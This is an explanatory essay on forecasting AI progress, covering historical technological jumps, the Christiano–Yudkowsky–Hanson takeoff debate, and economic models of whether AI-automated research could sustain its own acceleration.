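An insight can cause a jump in technology, as the discovery of fission eventually did for explosives. It can also let people foresee a jump, even one that requires no new ideas. Szilard thought of a chain reaction but could not say when anyone would achieve one. An engineer in 1950 could have used very old physics to show that the first intercontinental missile would cross the Atlantic far faster than anything before it.

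### Ten large jumps

Researchers have looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to get a baseline for AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends, from the size of warships to deaths from syphilis. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the same gain would have taken on the earlier trend, then subtracted the years that had passed. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose from about 35 kelvin in 1986 to 93 kelvin in 1987. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so the jump was 140 years.

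*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but many were in trends so patchy that a new data point almost anywhere would have been unsurprising. Ten events produced a jump of at least a century of progress that a researcher also judged was clearly outside the earlier trend. The paper discusses the causes of all ten.

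| Event | Jump, in years of earlier progress | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | over 1,000 | Egypt's first colossal stone building |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 400 | one engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | a cable long enough for a technology already in use on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | a heavier cable and new investors |
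| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | a wish to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | aeroplanes with enough range to cross |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | over 100 | a new theory of how stiff a long bridge must be |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | new physics and a vast budget |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | rockets with enough range to cross |
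| Copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | 140 | an unexpected class of materials |

Only two of the ten, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, closely followed a surprising discovery in basic science. The bridge relied on a design theory that nobody had yet confirmed. The telegraphs, the flight and the missile used inventions that had already worked over shorter distances, and the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun seem to have been built mainly because someone wanted something very large. Others could reasonably sort these cases differently. Grace leaves open whether insights cause more jumps than steady work does, and ten cases are too few to answer that.

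The study also can't be used to estimate how common jumps are in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group collected about ninety suggestions of developments that might have been sudden, then looked for data on some of them. About a third of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps, but the share is probably lower among trends that weren't chosen this way. The size of a jump also depends on the curve that the researchers extended. They normally expected straight-line or exponential growth, which puts the *Great Eastern* 400 years ahead of its time. The accelerating curve that fits the warships of the period would put it only 11 or 13 years ahead.

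Two of the trends were about AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. But measuring jumps in years suits slow trends better than fast ones. The image-recognition trend was only two years old when AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous, beat it by what Grace calls "a few years". If a new AI system achieved in one day what would otherwise have taken the field five years, it wouldn't count as a jump by the ten-year standard.

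### A jump that school physics could reveal

An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees lands at a distance of

R = v²/g,

where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 3,000 kilometres it must leave at about 5.4 kilometres per second, and its average speed over the ground is then about 7,500 knots. (Grace puts the minimum at about 7,000.) The previous record for carrying a weapon-sized load across the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by an aeroplane in 1945. A missile that managed 70% of the required speed would come down halfway across and wouldn't appear in the record at all.

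The first missile to cross therefore had to be far ahead of the aeroplanes. Anyone who knew the formula could have calculated the size of the jump in advance and estimated its date by extending the trend in rocket speeds. Grace likewise thinks someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted it. The 1919 flight was similar. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none of that progress showed in the transatlantic record until one could fly the whole distance.

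The standard theory of superconductivity misled forecasters. A physicist who trusted its supposed limit of about 30 kelvin would have been more surprised by the 1987 discovery of superconductivity well above that temperature than someone who had never heard of the theory.

### Arguments for a jump near general AI

Some people expect a jump when AI systems reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do roughly everything that people can. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, reviews eleven arguments for this and finds none convincing, though it treats the question as open.

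One of the eleven arguments depends directly on insight. If intelligence comes from a single simple algorithm, researchers might find it in one step, and that step would be very valuable. The review points out that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. According to the review, the argument would deserve to be taken seriously if there were both strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. If researchers already have the algorithm, the remaining work would be mostly adding hardware, which one would normally expect to bring gradual progress.

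Another argument is that a small technical improvement can be worth a lot if it crosses a threshold, as when a slightly better boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies by imagining a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres per second. If bullets now travel at 100, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Buyers then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed jumps without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were thousands of times more powerful per kilogram than earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same destruction. The reply works less well for software, because a developer who has paid for one system can copy it for very little.

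The review relies heavily on what it calls an "extremely low base rate" of jumps. When it was written, the group had verified about five. The 2020 count found more, and Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This weakens the review's starting assumption but does not strengthen any of the eleven arguments.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Hanson

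In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a general reason to expect warning. He argues that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people want the thing and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build the worse version first. We should therefore see AI that transforms the world over several years before we see AI that could transform it overnight.

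The history of technology gives him some support. Sixteen of AI Impacts' trends tracked a feature that wasn't the main reason for making the product, such as a ship's size, and these had 32 jumps of a century or more. Six others tracked roughly what the product was for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and had none. A measure seems to jump less when people are directly trying to improve it. But six trends are very few, and for cotton the researchers set aside two apparent jumps of over a thousand years each because they suspected that their data was missing earlier machines.

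The slow takeoff that Christiano expects would still be fast by ordinary standards. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. A blog post, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but very steeply. In 2021 Christiano still gave a probability of about 30% to a takeoff that was fast by his definition.

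In a written exchange with Christiano that year, Yudkowsky accepted that something always improves continuously, but denied that it has to be the thing people care about. He wrote that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only an hour before. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none that did the same thing 80% slower. On this view, a system may have 95% of a later system's technology and almost none of its effect. His main example is our own species. Chimpanzees share most of our genes and have similar brains, yet they haven't travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage that describes this as a light hint that general intelligence resembles a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

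Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so those abilities could appear as a side effect, whereas AI companies are working directly towards useful systems and will sell whatever partly works. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still reached humans with a fairly small change to an ape's brain. He concluded that a step with very wide effects exists among possible designs, and that people could stumble on a similar one. He seems right that such a step exists, but the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence about whether AI developers will reach one before they have profited from many lesser systems.

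The nuclear pile also supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky allows. It gave no useful power before it went critical, but Fermi could measure its approach to that point for weeks. So there can be warning of a jump even without a half-useful product, at least for someone who knows what to measure.

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on the same subject in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view that AI would arrive gradually, like the Industrial Revolution, as many people improved many technologies and each improvement made others possible. Hanson asks how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of the total gain comes from the few largest ideas. If most of it comes from thousands of small improvements, no single insight can put one team far ahead. He points out that citations are distributed among papers in much the same way in many fields,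 which suggests that AI research isn't unusually lumpy, though citations only roughly measure how much an idea improved anything. AI Impacts attributes 14% of all progress in an average trend to large, clear jumps, or 38% in the trends that had at least one. Those figures fit Hanson's view fairly well, but they allow for occasional exceptions, and Yudkowsky argues only that AGI will be one.

### An observation that would separate them

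Looking back at the record won't settle the dispute. Yudkowsky predicted that however sudden the change was, people would be able to point to earlier systems and say they had foreshadowed it, so a fair test has to fix the measure in advance.

One could test Christiano's view against Yudkowsky's by choosing twenty valuable jobs that no AI system can yet do alone, such as running a company's computer security for a month, and recording every quarter how much customers pay for AI systems that do each of them. Christiano's argument implies that for nearly all of these jobs, several competing companies will earn a tenth of the eventual amount at least a year or so before anyone earns all of it. If Yudkowsky is right, one developer's new system should raise earnings from almost nothing to most of the eventual total for some of the most important jobs. A company could test Hanson's claim by retraining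 its best system without the most important new method of the past year. If most of that year's improvement disappears, the innovation was lumpy, meaning that a single method accounted for most of the progress.

One small test dates from early 2022, when Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded their probabilities that an AI system would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, which favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two. This is mild evidence. But a slightly worse version did come first. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took far more time than human contestants get.

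### The change of pace in 2024

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, are the best recent example of what may be a new insight. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The company reported that its earlier model GPT-4o scored 12% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, while the full version of o1 scored 74%.

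Progress in general also sped up around that time. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before.

Reasoning models could have started the acceleration even though April is five months before o1-preview. The April date is compatible with a modest jump in September, as well as with a real change in the spring. Suppose that the index had risen by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points with the new model, and then risen by 15 points a year. A researcher who fitted two straight lines that meet would extend the steeper line backwards until it crossed the other. The lines would cross 3/(15 − 8) years, or about five months, before September, which is in April.

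This wasn't a jump by AI Impacts' measure, because after two years at the faster pace the index stood about 14 points above its old trend, which is less than two years' progress at the old rate. It was a change in the growth rate, and such changes are common. Grace found at least one sharp change of pace in 15 of 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a change of pace coincided with a jump, so a jump may be a sign that progress will stay fast. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace made this count quickly and recommends checking it before relying on it.

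Ordinary growth in training compute can't explain why the pace nearly doubled, because compute had been growing several-fold a year since long before 2024. But the main ingredients of reasoning models weren't new either. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning had produced AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016. OpenAI discovered that the two work well together when the model is already good and a computer can check its answers.

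Others copied the combination quickly once they knew it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method and an open model in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Much of the later improvement came from spending. OpenAI reported using about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. Developers could raise spending on this stage so quickly because they had spent very little on it before. Most plausibly, an insight opened up a neglected use for computing power, and resources then produced most of the gain. This supports Hanson's view in one respect, since no company kept the advantage for long, but it also supports Yudkowsky's, since nobody could have extrapolated the improvement from the scores of models that answered immediately.

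A few people did foresee the direction. Andy Jones showed in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that programs playing the game Hex could make up for less training by searching longer during play. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built programs that beat people at poker, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make such methods general. He said that success might one day bring language models a thousand times better than GPT-4, but he gave no date, and he was describing a project he was about to work on. This is weaker evidence that insights can be foreseen than it may seem, because many other researchers announced promising ideas in those years and most of those ideas have been forgotten.

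### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that forecasts of this kind have a logical limit. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, so nobody can predict the course of history insofar as it depends on new knowledge. Popper applied this to any scientific predictor, whether a person, a machine or a society of predictors that share their results.

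Alasdair MacIntyre retells the argument as a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody is going to invent it later.

The argument is sound for the full content of an idea, but people can still predict what an idea will achieve. MacIntyre's forecaster could have said, without inventing anything, that within ten years somebody would find a way to move a heavy load without dragging it. Popper says that his argument leaves room for many predictions about society, such as an economist's claim that one development will follow under certain conditions.

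It also doesn't apply to an idea that somebody has already had, and the effects of an idea often come years later. Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear explosion, and sixteen between the first powered flight and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Brown's announcement came fourteen months before o1-preview. During such a gap, a forecaster needs to recognise that an existing idea is important, which is difficult but not logically impossible. But the warning may be short. The record-breaking superconductor appeared only about a year after the first discovery in its class.

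The argument also doesn't rule out estimating how often ideas arrive. Suppose that a field has had three ideas of a certain importance in thirty years, at random intervals. The rate is then about one per decade, and the chance of at least one more in the next five years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. This estimate is imprecise because three events are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about one idea in fifty years to one in three and a half, so the chance for the next five years could be as low as 10% or as high as 77%. People must also agree on which past ideas were important enough to count, and they usually decide this after seeing the results.

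### Insight and sustained work

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes predicted advances that need only sustained work, which it calls "grind", from those that need a new insight. Its main example of grind is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Thousands of engineers contributed, and their successes and setbacks averaged out into a regular trend. Its example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians have worked on since 1859. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Predicting insights in AI may be even harder, because people can at least state the Riemann hypothesis, whereas nobody knows which insights AI still needs.

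A calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks done one after another, each taking a month on average, with a standard deviation of a month. If the delays are independent, the project takes 100 months on average, with a standard deviation of 10 months. Now suppose another project needs a single idea, which has the same chance of coming each month until it does, and the average wait is also 100 months.

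| | Average | Standard deviation | Range with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks in a row | 100 months | 10 months | 87 to 113 months |
| One idea | 100 months | 100 months | 11 to 230 months |

Both forecasters know the average exactly, but only the first can name a date to within about a year. The second can't say whether to expect the idea next year or in nineteen years, and waiting doesn't help, because after 50 months without the idea, the average remaining wait is still 100 months. Real projects lie somewhere between these cases, since delays in one task often spread to others, and researchers sometimes know they are getting close to an idea.

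Armstrong and his colleagues based their conclusion on argument and a handful of case studies, not on a comparison of the accuracy of two large groups of forecasts. They also warn that forecasters who assume grind is enough have to show that no insight is missing. They thought forecasts about copying a human brain into software came closest to meeting this condition, because people could list the technical steps involved. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in one summer on problems that still needed several new insights, such as how machines could use language.

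A field can move from one kind of forecasting problem to the other. In 2022, a forecaster trying to predict when language models would pass hard mathematics exams needed to know, among other things, whether somebody would make reinforcement learning work for reasoning. By early 2025 the method was public, and the question had become how much developers would spend on it and how fast scores would rise as a result. Forecasts made in that second situation deserve more trust, until the method stops raising scores and progress depends on another idea.

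The wait for new ideas also depends on whether researchers need just one of several ideas or all of them. If any one of five unrelated ideas would be enough, each with an average wait of 100 months, the first will arrive after 20 months on average. If researchers need all five, and can look for each only after finding the one before, the average wait is 500 months.

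## Can theory say when AI research would sustain its own acceleration?

If AI systems do AI research, each improvement can speed up the search for the next one. In theory, this loop can keep accelerating progress without more human researchers or chips only if its strength exceeds 1, as with the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor. Estimates fall on both sides of 1. The most detailed calculation of 2026 puts the strength below 1, but using other published figures could reverse that result.

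### From Turing's pile to a growth rate

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile and an idea to a neutron entering it. He suggested that most minds are below critical size, because an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one new idea. A few are above it, and in them a single idea can grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be above critical size too.

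In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

That word is too strong, because each machine could improve on the last without causing an explosion. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good's argument needs a further premise about how quickly improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky took up that question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked how fast a mind would grow if it kept reinvesting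 its abilities in improving itself. He called this an open problem.

### How r sets the threshold

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next two doublings of efficiency take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and if that continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months.

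Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last, because the number of AI researchers has doubled in the meantime. Economists express this with a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers share the work, so its length changes by a factor of

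2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The factor is below 1 exactly when r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 3 months |

This threshold makes less difference than the one in a nuclear pile. A chain reaction dies out if its multiplication factor is slightly below 1, but at r = 0.8 software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in about two years. Because r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, a forecaster also needs to know how fast progress is when AI takes over the research. Software must eventually approach physical limits, so r can't stay above 1 forever.

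The usual growth equation separates two effects that r combines. If A is software efficiency and I is research input, then

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β,

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, I grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises if λ is larger than β, which again means that r is above 1.

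The table uses λ = 1, which means that no work is duplicated. Duplication doesn't move the threshold for a given r, but it brings the factors closer to 1. If λ is 0.4, each doubling takes 0.95 times as long as the last at r = 1.2, and 1.07 times as long at r = 0.8.

### Published estimates of r

People can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing past progress with the human effort behind it. The best data come from computer chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied the development of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. It measured progress by how much less computing power newer versions needed to play as well as older ones, and research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day.

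For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over 4 to 21 years. They used the number of people publishing papers in each field as its research input, and combined these figures with a very broad starting assumption about r.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
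| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

(The range for chess comes from the standard error of 0.15.) Only the range for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, lies entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson consider that field less relevant to advanced AI than computer vision.

The ranges understate the uncertainty because they leave out the possibility that the growth equation is wrong or that the researchers measured the wrong inputs. For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues couldn't establish from 66 data points that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. Estimates of r also depend on the method. For Stockfish, simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55% a year, by that of testing, 23%, would give an r of 2.4 instead of 0.83.

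Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) raises the same problem with inputs. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting one company's staff leaves out research published elsewhere. Erdil and colleagues add that growing computing power for experiments may have contributed to progress. If so, estimates that credit all progress to researchers are too high for a world where the number of chips stays fixed.

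Eth and Davidson nevertheless think r is probably above 1. They rely mainly on Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, so they don't provide a second measurement. They also cite preliminary, unpublished work by Epoch AI that suggests r is at least as high for language models. They add that measures of efficiency leave out new abilities, such as those a model gained when developers trained it to be a helpful assistant instead of just continuing text. That is a good reason to think the efficiency figures are too low, but nobody has measured by how much.

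The same data influence economic forecasts. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and divides an assumed λ of 0.4 by it to get a β of 0.32. It allows β to vary over a roughly tenfold range. If that range is centered on 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, and λ stays at 0.4, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.

### When chips or people run short

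The condition so far assumes that research needs only researchers, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

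A simple formula shows how a shortage of chips changes the threshold. Suppose that

research effort = labour^a × experimental compute^(1 − a),

where a is the weight of labour. If compute stays fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency A, research effort grows only as A^a. Progress then speeds up if

a × r > 1.

With equal weights, r has to exceed 2, and only the central estimate for SAT solvers does. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, each input's share of spending indicates its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share applied to research as a whole, r would have to exceed 3.

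The formula also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, additional AI researchers will wait for chips, and no value of r is enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues say that attempts to measure how far labour can replace compute have been inconclusive.

But Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs grow with A, and the condition returns to r > 1. So the condition depends heavily on whether researchers can test their ideas on small models or have to use large ones.

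Some evidence suggests that small models are a poor guide. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the possible consequence with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms have no effect until developers have more compute to use them with, so capability stops at T² however good AI researchers become. There is a less discouraging explanation, though. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looking for exactly that. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for different ones.

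A shortage of people changes the threshold in the same way as a shortage of chips. Suppose AI does part of the research, with weight a, and a fixed number of people do the rest. At the central estimate for computer vision, 1.44, progress would begin to sustain its own acceleration when a reached 69%. The threshold would fall to 41% at the top of the range (2.42), while at the bottom (0.82) even complete automation wouldn't be enough. Because the range is so wide, knowing exactly how quickly AI was taking over research wouldn't be enough to predict when, or whether, it would cross the threshold.

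An acceleration could also stop soon after it began. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that step's compute to almost nothing, training as a whole becomes at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt, and think AI is very likely to produce some because it will be better at improving some parts of training than others. They also think AI could accelerate on easily checked tasks, such as optimising code, without accelerating at most economically valuable work.

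Better AI systems earn more revenue, which could relieve the shortage of chips if developers spend it on computing power. This second feedback loop is slower because companies need time to sell the systems and build data centres.

Even people who take a software-driven acceleration seriously are unsure how large it would be. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that, once AI systems can do all AI research, software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. They give about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. These are guesses informed by a model, and r is one of the model's inputs.

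### An estimate from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI research had already crossed the threshold by September 2026. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research plays the role of r. They set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and set the effect of algorithms to 6.5, which means a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 15 points. The remaining quantity, the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

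Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to sustain an acceleration, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that gain directly, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. This is less than the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

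That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on which published figures are used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms as a whole have been improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per point. The engineers' fourfold gain would then exceed it. But technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points that is 2% to 4% per point, below even the lower threshold.

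Self-reports are weak evidence for either answer. In July 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues reported that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower. Even when AI does save engineering time, research output doesn't rise in proportion if experiments still have to wait for chips.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points had each added 1% to productivity, the last eight would have needed to add about 18% each to reach a fourfold gain, and the loop would already be above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

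AI systems were doing more of the work by 2026. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared research decisions made by people and by Claude, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and both results come from the company that sells Claude.

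OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find the systems very useful. Research inputs may therefore also have grown faster than the threefold rate in the calculation. If algorithms didn't improve faster to match, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen. The Capabilities Index stayed close to its existing trend in 2026, which is consistent with AI helping research but not yet producing a sustained acceleration. However, the index would show an acceleration late, because work on a new model starts well before anyone can score it.

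### How close this comes to the pile

Fermi had a control variable, an equation and a signal. For AI research, the control variable is the total strength of the feedback loop. It combines r with the shares of the work that depend on people and chips, much as k combined a pile's size, purity and shape. Theorists derived the critical value of 1 from the equation without observing a system that had crossed it, and few other AI thresholds are as well defined.

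The comparison fails because the signal for AI is much less precise. Fermi's measurements implied a value of k∞ within three or four thousandths of the true one, whereas the range for r in computer vision runs from 0.82 to 2.42. The growth equation could also omit something important, as the calculation for the Hanford reactor omitted xenon. One candidate is a shortage of good training data, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a possible bottleneck, though they have very little information about what developers spend on data.

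Much of the missing information already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They suggest that a company could find out how much a shortage of compute slows research by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both.

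Suppose managers said that doubling the number of researchers would raise progress by 40%, and that doubling both inputs would double it. Labour's weight in the simple formula above would then be log₂ 1.4, or about 0.49. With a fixed number of chips, AI research could sustain its own acceleration only if r was above about 2.1, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needed.

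## How should the lack of a theory change confidence in a timeline?

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI will reach some level. Without a reliable theory of where the threshold lies, a forecaster has little basis for confidence in an early or late date, so her distribution should usually be wide. Its width depends on how much she trusts her model and what she would believe without it. Developers can tie some decisions to test results instead of dates, but only if the tests leave them enough time to act.

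### Smoke without an alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that nobody should wait for a clear sign that AGI is near before working on its safety. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

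Yudkowsky explains this by people's fear of looking foolish. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everybody hears the alarm and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected there to be evidence that AGI was coming but no similar shared signal, because after any impressive result people could argue that the task had been easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

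Yudkowsky also argued that hardly anyone knows enough to say confidently that AGI is decades away, because that would require knowing which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find. He suspected that researchers who gave distant dates were describing how hard the problem felt with their current tools, and a problem can feel that hard whether the solution is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

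The story of Wright's forecast is weak evidence, since people repeat it because he was so wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose experts say "decades away" 95% of the time when that is true, and 80% of the time when the invention is two years off. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that it was two years off should lower that only to about 8.6% after hearing experts say "decades away".

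Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems were then getting 50% to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that they wouldn't reach 80% or 90%. Soon afterwards, another group reported scores of up to 70%, which didn't refute the prediction but came much closer to doing so.

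The same reasoning counts against confidence that AGI is near. Someone who predicts AGI in two years also has to know what is missing and that developers can supply all of it in time. Yudkowsky accepted much of this, writing that after the next breakthrough, people still wouldn't know how many more they needed.

### How much should a doubtful model count?

Most people who publish a timeline do have a model, and the difficulty is deciding how far to trust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for this, which they developed for catastrophes such as an accident at a particle accelerator. When experts calculate the probability of an event X, they are really calculating it on the assumption that their argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, then

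P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose experts argue that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that their argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it does, the total is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

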